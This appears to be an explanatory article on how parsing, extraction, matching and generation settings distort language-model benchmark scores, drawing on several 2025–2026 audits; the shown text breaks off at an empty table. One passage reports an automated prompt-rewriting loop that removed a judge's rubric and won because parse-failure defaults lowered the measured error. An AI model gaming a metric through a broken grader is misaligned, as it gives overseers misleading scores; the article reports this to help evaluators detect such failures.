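# Format and Parsing Failures in the Automated Evaluation of Language Models

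## What happens between a model's answer and its reported score?

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions that researchers use to compare language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Published results usually give one number per model, for instance 84% on a test of general knowledge. Language models answer in text, and software does nearly all the work of turning thousands of these answers into that number. The evaluation pipeline is the chain from test questions to reported score, and the candidate model is the model under evaluation.

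Pipelines contain ordinary programming mistakes. The code may miss an answer that is plainly there, pick up the wrong letter, or enter a default value where a grade is missing. The resulting error is often only a point or two out of a hundred, but in the worst documented cases it is larger than the score.

### A multiple-choice question

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. The documentation page for Inspect Evals' *MMLU*, a version of the test for the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, shows a sample question about which constellation is a bright W shape in the northern sky. The options are Centaurus, Cygnus, Cassiopeia and Cepheus, and the right answer is Cassiopeia, option C. The prompt consists of an instruction followed by the question and its options. The instruction requires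 the whole reply to have the form `ANSWER: $LETTER`, where `$LETTER` is replaced by one of the four option letters.

The candidate model generates a reply. An extractor, the code or model that finds the final answer in a longer text, then pulls out a letter. The pipeline compares that letter with the reference answer, records a 1 for a match or a 0 otherwise, and averages the results over all questions.

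Many extractors are regular expressions. A regular expression, or regex, is a written text pattern that code searches for. Weights & Biases, a company that makes tools for tracking machine-learning experiments, has a short example built on the pattern `Final Answer:\s*([A-F])`. The `\s*` allows any amount of blank space, the brackets capture one letter from A to F, and a setting makes capitals and small letters equivalent. Adapted to the constellation prompt, the pattern becomes `ANSWER:\s*([A-D])`. Here it is at work on three invented replies, all from a model that knows the answer:

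| Reply | Letter extracted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "ANSWER: C" | C | Read correctly |
| "The W is Cassiopeia, so the answer is C." | none | Missed |
| "Answer: a W shape means Cassiopeia, so C." | A | Misread, marked wrong |

The missed reply has no colon after "answer", so the pattern matches nothing. This is a parse failure, an output from which the extractor obtains no valid answer. The misread reply is a misextraction, in which extraction succeeds but returns something other than the answer the model gave, in this case the article "a". Misextraction can also give a model credit for a wrong answer. All four constellations begin with C, so a model that wrongly replied "Answer: Cepheus" would get full marks.

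Two more things can affect the score after extraction. One is a matching error, where the code wrongly compares a correctly extracted answer with the reference, for example by treating "5 dollars" and `$5` as different. The other is the denominator policy, the rule for whether unreadable replies count toward the total. If a model answers 1,000 questions, with 700 marked right and 100 unreadable, its score is 70% of all questions or 77.8% of the readable ones.

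The steps between a model's answer and its score aren't standardized, even for simple tests. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently, compared the code that four popular libraries use for GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions. One OpenAI library's prompt requires a last line of the form `Answer: $LETTER`, while another's requires only that the final answer be one of the options. The default temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token, ranged from 0 to 1. When Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures on OpenAI's gpt-oss model, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a difference too small to be statistically significant on 198 questions. Developers' own GPQA-Diamond scores also matched those from independent runs. So these choices may not matter much for a recent model on a test whose answers are easy to parse.

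### An open-ended answer

An essay or a code review has no answer letter to extract, so evaluators often give such outputs to a judge, a language model that grades a candidate model's output. The judge's prompt contains the task, the candidate's answer, a rubric (the grading criteria) and an instruction to return a verdict. The verdict is the label or number for that one item, such as a whole number from 1 to 5.

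The judge's reply is also text. It might be a paragraph of reasons followed by `{"score": 4}` in JSON, a standard notation for labelled data. The pipeline needs an extractor to pull out the 4 before it can average the scores. A judge may well handle a missing colon in the candidate's answer but omit something the extractor requires from its own reply.

Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a case in which a parser's default scores made a broken judge appear more accurate. The judge rated collections of code from 1 to 5 on qualities such as readability and robustness, and its ratings differed from the reference ratings by 0.96 points on average. A second model repeatedly rewrote the judge's instructions, and software kept whichever version reduced the error. One rewrite replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder. With nothing to grade against, the judge returned prose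 without any rating fields. The parser hit an error on each reply and silently entered a 3 for every quality. These 3s happened to be closer to the reference ratings than the original judge's mix of 4s and 5s, so the measured error fell to 0.92 and the software selected the prompt without a rubric as the best version. Only a human audit caught the failure. This is a single incident in an early prototype, so it doesn't show how common such fallbacks are, but each step involved ordinary code.

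A judge model can also fail to return any score. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) used a panel of judges that included reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. The token limit was set for a score alone, so those judges returned empty text. The panel lost a judge, but the reported design still listed it.

### The pipeline as a formula

The multiple-choice question and the judged answer went through the same stages. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, write them as one nested function:

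S = A(E(I(m, P(D))))

It reads from the inside out.

- D is the dataset: the questions and their reference answers.
- P is the prompt specification, which turns each question into the text that the model receives. It covers instructions, worked examples, chat formatting and any demand for a fixed answer format.
- I is the inference procedure. It takes the model, m, and the prompts, and yields replies. Its settings include the randomness of generation, the maximum length and the strings at which generation stops.
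- E is extraction and scoring, from raw reply to graded item. Berriche and colleagues put the denominator policy here.
- A is aggregation, the rule that combines item and task results into the benchmark score, S.

The model is one part of the formula. Whoever builds or runs the benchmark chooses the rest, and changing any of it can change S even if m stays the same.

Berriche and colleagues at the Qatar Computing Research Institute used this scheme in an audit published in September 2026. The audit covered eight cybersecurity benchmarks with 48,662 scored questions across 23 tasks, ranging from multiple-choice recall to rating the severity of a software vulnerability. They ran ten models: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, four general models with downloadable weights, and four models specialized in cybersecurity. For each benchmark, they reconstructed the pipeline once from its documentation and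 once from its released code, and noted where the two disagreed. Where they could, they changed one setting at a time and measured the effect.

Some of those changes needed only re-scoring, which applies a changed extractor or scoring rule to stored outputs without rerunning the candidate model. Since the outputs are identical, any difference in score must come from the changed extractor or rule. Changing the prompt or the generation settings requires new outputs, so the measured effect also includes any other changes in the model's replies.

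The audit identified 15 failure modes, recurring features of a pipeline that can change a score with no change in the model's ability. Of 120 combinations of benchmark and failure mode, 34 showed the problem. The largest effects exceed 80 percentage points (pp), and putting all benchmarks on one standardized pipeline moved nine of the ten models by at least three ranks on at least one benchmark. For some failure modes, the typical effect is far smaller than the largest one. Switching between extractors changed one model's score by 79.7 pp, but the median change among the eight affected models was 1.3 pp. Scoring by the model's answer probabilities instead of its generated text changed scores by up to 40.9 pp, with a median of 2.8 pp. For other failure modes, the typical effect was also large. The four models affected by a literal placeholder in one benchmark's answer template scored a median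 of 81.3 pp below their peers. On tasks that involve identifying who was behind an attack, the choice of scoring rule made a median difference of 33.5 pp across all ten models.

Berriche and colleagues tested only cybersecurity, which they chose partly because failures are unusually easy to see there. Extraction shows the same pattern elsewhere, with effects that are usually small but in rare cases extreme. On an easy school-science test, *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports regex parse failure rates below 1% for most models and 98.7% for one small model.

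### Why the errors stay hidden

A program can raise an exception when it encounters something it cannot handle, which stops the run unless other code deals with the exception. The Weights & Biases extractor does this when it finds no answer. Because one odd reply could then stop a run of ten thousand, developers may catch the exception and record a zero, a blank or a middle score instead. The output then shows no trace of the failure unless someone counts it. A misextraction never raises an exception, because the extractor did find a letter.

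The score from a parsing failure tends to look reasonable, because an unreadable answer gets the same zero as a wrong one. *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026) describes a case from a set of research tasks for AI agents in which a model correctly refused a request, but in words that the grader's regex did not cover. The error was visible only in the transcript. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in official published records. On a synthetic reasoning test, the stored replies of the Pythia models, an older research family, were empty and had scored zero, which few readers would have questioned for weak models. When Batzner and colleagues ran the models themselves, the replies contained text and earned low scores above zero.

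Adding questions reduces sampling error but does not correct errors in answer extraction. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly, but the extractor misses one in twenty of its correct replies, so the expected score is 76%. The usual 95% confidence interval around a score p from n questions is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). With 100 questions, a score of 76% has an interval of about ±8.4 percentage points, which includes the true 80%. The interval narrows to ±2.6 points with 1,000 questions and ±0.8 with 10,000, and both exclude the true value.

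Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found the same effect in simulations of a broader problem, the choice of prompt and judge. Adding questions reduces the uncertainty from the choice of questions but not the uncertainty from using only one prompt and one judge, so conventional confidence intervals contain the true value less often as the test grows. The size of the effect depends heavily on the task. On MMLU, Messing's four prompt variants gave accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%, while on a safety benchmark the choice of judge was the largest source of variation.

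Anand used 350,000 judgments to study error in benchmarks scored by judges. Part of the error comes from judges disagreeing about which systems are better. The variance of this part is σ²/n, where σ² measures the disagreement and n is the number of judges. Adding questions doesn't reduce it, so with a single judge it stays at σ² however long the test is. Anand found this limit serious when judges score one answer at a time and negligible when they pick the better of two.

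### Three versions of MMLU

Many people first learned how much the pipeline matters from *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, published in 2023 by Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly released models. Its leaderboard ranked these models by benchmark score. Users noticed that LLaMA-65B, a Meta model then in first place, had a much lower MMLU score there than in Meta's own paper. To find out why, Hugging Face ran eight models through three programs for the same test: the original code from the benchmark's creators at UC Berkeley, Stanford's HELM, and the EleutherAI Harness, which the leaderboard used.

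The prompts differed in small ways. For example, the Harness left out the line naming the subject and put the word "Choices:" before the options. The rules for reading an answer differed more. The original code took whichever of the four letters the model gave the highest probability, even if the model would have continued with some other word. HELM had the model generate its answer and checked for the right letter, so any other word scored zero. The Harness scored each complete answer, letter and text together, by summing the log probabilities of its tokens.

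| Model | HELM (%) | Harness (%) | Original (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.7 | 48.8 | 63.6 |
| Falcon-40B | 57.1 | 52.7 | 55.8 |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.3 | 45.7 | 58.4 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 25.6 | 33.3 | 26.2 |
| LLaMA-13B | 47.1 | 37.7 | 47.0 |
| LLaMA-7B | 33.9 | 34.2 | 35.1 |
| Falcon-7B | 27.8 | 35.0 | 25.4 |
| RedPajama-7B | 27.5 | 34.0 | 26.9 |

LLaMA-65B scored 14.9 pp lower under the Harness than under HELM. No fixed correction would have repaired the leaderboard, because the Harness lowered strong models' scores, raised weak models' scores, and barely changed LLaMA-7B's. Falcon-40B beat LLaMA-65B under the Harness but trailed it by more than 6 pp under the other two programs. HELM and the original code gave every model scores within 2.4 pp of each other, which suggests that full-answer scoring caused most of the difference. But Hugging Face changed the prompt and scoring rule together,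 so the comparison does not show how much each contributed. All three programs ran as written, and no regex failed.

The Harness developers changed their MMLU code to match the original, and Hugging Face began re-running the leaderboard. Mai and Liang (2024), in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, later re-tested 25 models with largely uniform prompts and compared the results with the developers' own figures. The median gap was only 1.2 pp, and the largest was 5.0 pp, for Claude 2.1. Claude 3 replied in full sentences where HELM expected a single letter, until they made an exception and added an instruction to answer with only the letter.

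Hugging Face's leaderboard closed in March 2025, as burtenshaw announced on the company's site. Its successor for reported scores is a feature that lets any user attach evaluation results to a model's page and records who changed what (InfoQ, 2026). Batzner and colleagues are building a similar shared database. It covers more than 22,000 models, and the results they collected came in 31 different formats. They keep both of LLaMA-65B's MMLU scores as valid records and note the different set-ups beside them.

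## How do answer-extraction rules misread correct answers?

Parse failures, misextractions and matching errors can each cost a model the credit for a right answer.

### A reply for each kind of error

*BERT-as-a-Judge* contains a clear example of a parse failure. The prompt told models to end with "Final answer:" followed by the answer. One question, which came with a passage on the psychology of identity, asked what the ISA is, and the reference answer was "Identity Structure Analysis (ISA)". Llama-3 1B, a small model from Meta, replied that the ISA, or Identity Structure Analysis, is a methodology for mapping how people see themselves and others. The reply was correct but didn't include "Final answer:", so the regex returned nothing.

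The same study reports a matching error on an answer from Falcon-3 7B. A triangle has sides AB = 6, BC = 8 and CA = 10, and the question asks for the square of the angle bisector AD. The model correctly calculated 45 and wrote `Final answer: \( \boxed{45} \)`, with the number inside typesetting commands. This time the regex found the answer, but the comparison with the reference, a plain 45, failed.

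*Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (Jo, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of misextraction from Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model. On a multiple-choice question where the test expected a letter, the model gave its final answer as the text of an option, inside typesetting commands. A rule that takes the last single capital letter returned "C", which was a unit of measurement in that text. Of four other rules, only one identified the final answer correctly. Another found nothing, a third picked up an answer from the middle of the reasoning, and the fourth returned the option's text.

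Counting empty results reveals only the parse failures. Finding the other two errors means reading replies or grading them a second way.

### First match, last match, final line

A long reply often contains several possible answers, so an extractor needs a rule for choosing among them. Berriche and colleagues quote a reply from Llama-3.3 that three common rules would treat differently. The model was asked to match a software vulnerability to its category in CWE, a standard list of software weaknesses, and to put only the category's number on the last line. It first gave the correct answer, CWE-79, then switched to CWE-184 and then CWE-707, rejected that too, and continued without settling. A first-match rule marks this reply correct. A last-match rule returns whichever number came last. A final-line rule finds no line with just a number and returns nothing, which seems the fairest result,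 since the model never gave a final answer.

First-match rules go wrong when a model repeats the question or explains before it answers. SECURE, one of the benchmarks in the audit, includes 1,072 multiple-choice questions about known attack techniques, and the extractor took the first option letter in each reply. On 950 of these questions, the cybersecurity model Primus-Merged wrote an explanation or repeated the list of options. A repeated list begins with A, so the extractor recorded A. The model scored 48 percentage points below its peers. That gap doesn't measure only misread right answers, because Berriche and colleagues compared the model with other models rather than rescoring the same replies. Some of the replies may have contained no clear choice.

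Rules that take the last match suit models that reason before answering, because the conclusion usually comes at the end and a model that corrects itself gets credit for the correction. They fail when something resembling an answer follows the actual answer. Jo and colleagues report that the looser of two rules in the EleutherAI Harness tended to pick up the last capital letter of any text, so they restricted it to option letters in brackets. They also point out a weakness in patterns built around phrases such as "the correct answer is". If a question asks which statement is *not* correct, the model will probably discuss the correct ones as it reasons, and the pattern may return one of those.

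A final-line rule ignores stray letters in the reasoning, but it can miss the answer if the model keeps writing afterward. Berriche and colleagues measured how often this matters using CVSS vectors, coded strings that describe the severity of a vulnerability. In `CVSS:3.1/AV:N/AC:L/...`, for example, `AV:N` means an attacker can reach the flaw over a network. In CTI-Bench, models are told to put the vector on the last line, but the released extractor takes the last vector anywhere in the reply. A related benchmark, AthenaBench, uses only the final line. The researchers applied both rules to the same 10,000 CTI-Bench replies, 1,000 from each of ten models. At least one rule found a vector in 7,142 replies, and the two rules disagreed on 30.4% of those, or 21.7% of all replies.

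The two rules disagreed at most 0.1% of the time for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Among replies where either rule found a vector, they disagreed 44.4% of the time for Llama-3.3 and 96.5% for Primus-Merged. In one case, Primus-Merged gave the correct vector and then filled the rest of a 32-line reply with unrelated text about a course unit. The rule that searched the whole reply found the right answer, but the final-line rule found nothing. These percentages measure disagreements rather than lost points, since a vector that only one rule finds may still be wrong.

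### Cascades of patterns

Many extractors try a strict pattern first and move to a looser one only if it fails. Berriche and colleagues print such a cascade for multiple-choice questions. Starting from the last line of the reply and working upward, it searches for:

1. "Answer:" or "Final answer:" followed by a letter from A to D;
2. a line that consists of one of those letters;
3. a line that begins with one of those letters, unless a closing bracket comes next;
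4. one of those letters standing alone anywhere in a line.

If every step fails, the code returns the whole last line.

Each step catches some replies that the earlier steps missed, but is also more likely to return something that was never an answer. As printed, step 3 extracts B from a line beginning with "Because". Step 4 capitalizes the text before searching it, so the article "a" counts as option A. Because a cascade nearly always returns something, it turns many parse failures into misextractions, and its low failure rate is weak evidence that it extracts answers correctly.

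In the audit, a judge model and a regex that searched for the final answer disagreed on 50,456 of 414,520 multiple-choice replies, or about 12%. A second judge agreed with the first on 98.1% of the disputed replies it re-graded, so the regex probably made most of the mistakes.

### One regex on 36 models

*BERT-as-a-Judge* measured the errors of regex grading across a much wider range of models and tests. It ran 36 models with downloadable weights, from 135 million to 70 billion parameters, on 15 tests: six of multiple choice, five of mathematics and four of context extraction, where the answer is a phrase from a passage supplied with the question. The pattern `Final answer:\s*(.+)` captured whatever followed those words. A second step compared the captured text with the reference, using exact match for option letters, the word-overlap score ROUGE-L for phrases, and the program Math-Verify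 for mathematical expressions.

To estimate the true scores, the researchers had another model, Nemotron-Super-v1.5, label each full reply right or wrong, given the question and its reference answer. Eleven people then checked a random sample. They made 3,212 annotations and agreed with the model on 97.5% of them. A third of the 80 disagreements involved replies that a reader could reasonably judge either way. The labels are reliable enough to establish a loss of 20 percentage points, but a difference of 1 or 2 points could be noise.

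The table shows, in percentage points, how far the regex score was above or below the labelled score for five of the models. The brackets split each difference into the part due to parse failures and the part due to matching. Misextractions count as matching because the study put every wrong verdict after a successful parse into that column.

| Model | Multiple choice | Context extraction | Mathematics |
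|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | −23.3 (−0.9 / −22.3) | −21.0 (−4.0 / −17.0) | −5.4 (−0.8 / −4.6) |
| Llama-3 70B | −1.1 (−1.1 / −0.1) | −18.4 (−0.1 / −18.3) | −30.4 (−29.0 / −1.4) |
| Gemma-3 27B | +0.1 (−0.1 / +0.2) | −28.7 (0.0 / −28.7) | −10.8 (−1.1 / −9.7) |
| Qwen-3 4B | −3.2 (−0.5 / −2.7) | −20.2 (0.0 / −20.2) | −12.0 (−5.3 / −6.7) |
| Qwen-3 32B | −23.8 (−0.5 / −23.3) | −25.1 (0.0 / −25.1) | −10.3 (−2.6 / −7.7) |

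When a regex extracted the answers, Llama-3 70B lost 30.4 percentage points (pp) on mathematics, 29.0 of them to parse failures. Most of the loss came from the harder tests. On MATH, which contains competition-style problems, the regex found no answer in 92.1% of the model's replies and lowered its score by 73.1 pp. On ASDiv, which contains simpler word problems, it found no answer in only 6.7%. The much smaller Llama-3 8B lost only 5.4 pp on mathematics overall, so comparing the two models by regex would badly understate the benefit of the larger one.

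Qwen-3 32B had the opposite problem on multiple choice. The regex almost always found its "Final answer:" line, yet the model lost 23.8 pp, nearly all in matching, probably because it wrote extra text after the letter. If a model writes "Final answer: C) Cassiopeia", the pattern captures "C) Cassiopeia", and an exact comparison with "C" fails. The smaller Qwen-3 4B lost only 3.2 pp, so larger models do not necessarily lose less.

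The most extreme case is SmolLM-2 1.7B on ARC-Easy, an easy school-science test. The regex lowered the model's score by 79.2 percentage points even though the parse failure rate was 0.0%, so monitoring parse failures alone would not have revealed the problem.

Most losses were far smaller. On MMLU, the median loss across all 36 models was about 6 pp, and eleven models came within 2 pp of their labelled scores. Occasionally the regex overstated a score, as on the science test GPQA, where it put Apertus-8B 5.8 pp above its labelled score.

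Uneven losses distort rankings the most. On context extraction, Qwen-3 32B lost 25.1 percentage points but fell only about one place on average, because most other models also lost heavily. On multiple choice, it lost slightly less but fell almost 18 places, because many other models lost very little. Gemma-3 4B rose about six places on multiple choice, although its own score hardly changed.

### How much of this is ROUGE-L's fault?

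ROUGE-L measures how many words the answer and the reference share in the same order. If L is the length of the longest shared sequence, with gaps allowed, then precision P is L divided by the number of words in the answer, and recall R is L divided by the number of words in the reference. The usual score combines them:

F = 2PR / (P + R)

If the reference is "Isaac Newton" and the model answers "It was Isaac Newton who discovered it first", both words of the reference appear in the answer, so recall (R) is 1. But they make up only two of the answer's eight words, so precision (P) is 0.25 and the F-score (F) is 0.4. This correct answer is marked wrong if the pass mark is 0.5, which *BERT-as-a-Judge* used by default for scores between 0 and 1.

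This probably explains much of the loss on context extraction. The Qwen-3 models and all but the smallest Gemma-3 model had parse failure rates of 0.3% or less on these tests, yet they lost between 13.8 and 30.8 percentage points. The study attributes such losses mainly to wordy answers that follow the format. Using a trained grader only for replies the regex could not parse raised agreement with the labels on context extraction from 73.0% to just 75.2%, so most of the errors must come after parsing.

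Still, the study didn't try another matcher on the same extracted phrases. The matching losses are an upper limit on the losses caused by ROUGE-L itself, because they would also include any misextractions. For some small models, ROUGE-L explains little of the total loss. Llama-3 1B lost 23.9 percentage points on context extraction, and 18.1 of those came from parse failures that no matcher could have prevented.

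Mathematics had a similar problem despite its specialized matcher. Matching errors lowered Falcon-3 7B's score by 24.1 percentage points on MATH but only 0.1 points on GSM8K, whose school word problems have plain numbers as answers. Several other models show the same contrast, which suggests that mathematical notation was the main obstacle.

### Which European model is better?

Losses of this size can decide which of two models appears better. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), the technical report on an open model for European languages, uses judges to score everything except translation, because rule-based extraction can be unreliable when models break the required format. With this method, EuroLLM-22B scored 69.8% on MMLU, and Apertus-70B, an open European model about three times its size, scored 67.9%.

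A regex would probably reverse that order. In the tests for *BERT-as-a-Judge*, regex grading lowered EuroLLM-22B's MMLU score by 12.7 pp, almost all in matching, and Apertus-70B's by only 3.5 pp. Subtracting these losses from the judge-graded scores turns EuroLLM-22B's lead of 1.9 pp into a deficit of about 7 pp. This calculation is rough because the two studies generated their replies with different settings. However, the regex also moved EuroLLM-22B down eight places in the MMLU ranking of 36 models and Apertus-70B up three, which is consistent with a reversal. Some of the people who measured the regex's effect on EuroLLM-22B had also worked on the model.

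### Exact match and prefix match

Re-scoring stored replies is the cleanest test of a matching rule. RedSage-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark of 30,000 multiple-choice questions, makes this easy because its code calculates three scores for every model and names none of them as official. Exact match accepts only the answer itself, prefix match accepts a reply that begins with the answer, and the third rule extracts a letter with a regex. Berriche and colleagues report all three:

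| Model | Exact match (%) | Prefix match (%) | Regex (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 90.7 | 90.7 | 90.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.5 | 91.3 | 91.0 |
| Qwen3.6 | 86.6 | 86.6 | 85.9 |
| Primus-Nemotron | 84.2 | 86.0 | 85.9 |
| Foundation-Sec | 79.1 | 79.1 | 78.2 |
| Llama-3.3 | 61.3 | 85.8 | 85.1 |
| RedSage-Qwen3 | 10.8 | 86.0 | 85.3 |
| Gemma-4 | 2.1 | 45.6 | 45.7 |
| Primus-Merged | 0.3 | 80.0 | 79.0 |
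| GPT-OSS | 0.1 | 0.1 | 25.5 |

Primus-Merged scored 0.3% under exact match and 80.0% under prefix match. It often gave the right letter and then continued in prose, which exact match marks as wrong. Prefix match can also be too strict. In about a quarter of GPT-OSS's replies, the regex found a correct answer that prefix match missed.

Across exact match, prefix match and regex extraction, scores varied by less than 2 pp for five of the audit's ten models and by more than 24 pp for the other five. The median spread between a model's highest and lowest score is about 13 pp, but no model is near that figure. The audit's median gap of 1.3 pp looks more reassuring, but it compares only exact and prefix match, and the largest gap between those two is 79.7 pp.

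The two leading proprietary models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, were both in the stable group. This fits the CVSS results and suggests that extraction errors on simple formats now matter much less for the strongest models than for small or specialized ones. The evidence is thin, however, because neither *BERT-as-a-Judge* nor Jo and colleagues tested any proprietary models.

### Long reasoning

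Reasoning models produce more text for an extraction rule to misread. Jo and colleagues tested five of these models: three sizes of Qwen3 and two 8-billion-parameter models named after DeepSeek's R1. They started with two rules adapted from the Harness, one that required a set phrase such as "The answer is" and one that searched for an option letter in brackets, then wrote a broader version of each. A fifth method changed the prompt to request a particular answer format, so its results come from different replies than those of the other four.

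On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, Qwen3-32B scored 15.3% under the strict rule and 72.1% under the Harness's built-in rule for that test. On GSM8K, it scored 3.3% under the Harness's strict rule, 33.3% under the looser one and 89.6% under a rule that accepted more phrasings. But the Llama-based R1 model scored lower on GSM8K under this broadest rule (63.1%) than under the Harness's looser rule (69.2%). A developer who tunes a rule on one model's replies can put another model at a disadvantage.

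The extraction rule also changed the models' rankings. On MMLU, the strict rule put the smallest Qwen3 model, the 8B, first, followed by the 32B and 14B. A broader rule put the 14B first and the 8B third. Under the best rule for each model, the 14B scored 83.8% and the other two 82.1%, so a modest extraction error was enough to reorder them. When the researchers had each model restate its final answer after reasoning, the three ranked in order of size.

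Jo and colleagues suggest that undisclosed extraction rules may explain some failures to reproduce published scores. Their own results indicate that other factors also matter. The testing firm Artificial Analysis had published an MMLU-Pro score of 79.8% for Qwen3-32B, but Jo and colleagues got only 63.0% using the firm's extraction rules. The gap of almost 17 percentage points probably comes from the prompt or the generation settings.

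## How do generation settings produce answers that cannot be read?

Extraction rules can only find an answer that the model has written. Generation settings can keep the answer out of the reply, in which case re-scoring the stored output cannot recover it.

A model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Five parts of the set-up can stop the answer from appearing where the extractor expects it:

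- A stop sequence is a string that ends generation as soon as the model produces it. If the string comes up before the answer, the reply ends there.
- The token budget is the maximum length of the reply. A model that is still reasoning when the budget runs out never gets to its answer.
- A chat template wraps the prompt in the markers that the model saw in training, which separate the user's message from the model's reply. With the wrong template, or none, a model may continue the prompt instead of answering it.
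- A reasoning span is the working that a reasoning model writes before its answer, usually between an opening and a closing marker. The pipeline has to let the span finish and then remove it, or the extractor may pick up an answer from the middle of the working.
- Sampling settings include the temperature. At temperature 0, known as greedy decoding, the model always takes the most probable token. A different choice early in the reply can lead to a different format.

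Four cases from the cybersecurity audit by Berriche and colleagues show how this happens. Each fault left most of the ten models unharmed.

| Benchmark | Fault | Models affected | Worst-hit model | Score with fault (%) | Comparison score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RedSage-Bench | Newline as stop sequence | 1 of 10 | Qwen3.6 | 0.0 | 85.9 |
| SecEval | Five-token budget | 1 of 10 | GPT-5.4 | 0.3 | 81.4 |
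| CyberMetric | Literal placeholder in prompt | 4 of 10 | Foundation-Sec | 1.0 | 91.9 |
| CyberMetric | Script omits the paper's sampling settings | 1 of 10 | Primus-Merged | 17.2 | 57.2 |

The comparison score is the same model's score after a repair, except for Foundation-Sec, where it is the median of the unaffected models.

### A newline and a five-token limit

RedSage-Bench's code ends generation at the first line break, which is reasonable for a model that writes "C" and then starts a new line, because it cuts off any rambling after the letter. Qwen3.6 begins with a reasoning span, and the first line break falls inside it, so generation stopped before the model answered. The pipeline received an empty reply, and the question scored zero.

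To fix the problem, Berriche and colleagues removed the newline stop sequence, raised the token budget from 100 to 2,048, and deleted the reasoning before extracting answers. Scores on the benchmark's five tasks rose by 81.4 to 90.1 percentage points. Because they made all three changes together, the newline may not have been the only cause of the low scores. With only 100 tokens, many replies would probably have ended mid-reasoning even without the stop sequence.

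SecEval's prompt asks only for option letters, which should fit within its limit of five tokens. The audit ran GPT-5.4 through Microsoft's Azure service, which rejects any limit below 16 tokens for that model, so all 2,189 requests failed. The evaluation code saved the error messages as if they were replies, and the extractor searched them for the letters A to D. On six or seven questions, the letters it found happened to match the reference answer, which produced the score of 0.3%. Raising the limit to 16 tokens fixed the problem.

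### The letter X

CyberMetric's prompt ends by telling the model to always reply in the format `ANSWER: X`, where X is a placeholder for the chosen letter. Four models usually failed to give a letter. Out of 500 questions, Foundation-Sec returned an empty reply to 490 and Primus-Nemotron to 401. Gemma-4 copied the placeholder on 404, often repeating it until it reached its token limit. Primus-Merged wrote more instructions instead of an answer on 343. The extractor accepts only A to D, so it recorded no answer for these replies, and the scorer marked them wrong.

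No extractor could have recovered an answer from the rejected replies, because none contained one. As with SECURE, the audit compared these models with unaffected peers, but differences in ability probably explain little of the gap. Under the audit's standardized pipeline, which changes the placeholder and several other settings, the lowest CyberMetric score among the ten models was 85.2%.

The same benchmark's code does not use the generation settings given in its paper. The paper specifies a temperature of 1.0, with each token drawn from at most the 50 most probable (top-k) and from the smallest set that covers 90% of the probability (top-p). The released script sets none of these, so in practice it uses greedy decoding. Switching to the paper's settings raised Primus-Merged's score by 40 points. Of the 274 questions whose result changed, 237 became correct and 37 became incorrect.

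This looks like the placeholder fault again. Under greedy decoding, Primus-Merged continued the prompt with lines such as a warning not to leave a space after the colon. With random sampling, it sometimes wrote `ANSWER: A` instead. The only other model whose score changed by more than 3 points was Primus-Nemotron, which rose 11.4 points, and the placeholder had disrupted its answers too. The median absolute change across all ten models was about 2 points. A clearer prompt would probably have removed most of the 40-point difference.

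### Settings written for older models

Many evaluation settings suit models that answer immediately. The original MMLU code, which compares letter probabilities, needs only one token. SecEval allows five tokens and RedSage-Bench allows 100. A reasoning model can use up that many tokens before it states an answer, and its reasoning is full of line breaks and stray letters. RedSage-Bench dates from 2026, so the problem also affects new benchmarks.

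None of the eight audited benchmarks documents its stop sequences, and only one documents a token budget that matches its code.

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) listed the settings behind published mathematics results for openly released reasoning models and found token limits from 3,000 to 32,768. When they lowered the limit for three such models, accuracy fell. But some cut-off replies would have been wrong even if completed. Replies close to 32,000 tokens were almost always wrong, and even among complete replies, the longer ones contained more errors.

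Hochlehnert and colleagues found that models trained to follow instructions lost accuracy without their chat template, whereas base models, which have not had that training, may do better without one. Using the same template for both can therefore favour a trained model over the base model it came from.

### How a weak baseline inflates a training gain

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check, mostly in mathematics and code. Researchers usually report how much the trained model improves on its base model. Suppose the base model solves a fraction a₀ of the test problems and the extractor can read a fraction r₀ of its replies. After training, the fractions are a₁ and r₁. If readability does not depend on whether the answer is right, then

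measured gain = r₁a₁ − r₀a₀ = r₁(a₁ − a₀) + a₀(r₁ − r₀)

The first term comes from better answers and the second from more readable ones. If a model solves 65% of problems both before and after training, but the share of its answers that can be read rises from 75% to 100%, its score rises by about 16 percentage points.

In a 2025 essay, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the base-model scores in seven much-discussed RLVR papers with official or standardized figures and found that most of the reported scores were far too low. Some trained models scored below the correctly measured base model. Likely causes of the low base-model scores included answer formats, parsing, temperature and output limits.

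One of the seven papers, *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved greatly on MATH-500, a subset of the MATH test, even when the training rewarded wrong answers or gave rewards at random. Another, *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), described training the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single problem. The papers reported base model scores of 49.4% for the 7B model and 36.0% for the 1.5B model. Hochlehnert and colleagues had measured 64.3% and 51.7% for the same models, using suitable templates, sampling settings chosen for each model, and an extractor built for mathematical notation.

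| Model and reward | Reported score before → after (%) | Reported gain (points) | Gain over re-measured baseline (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
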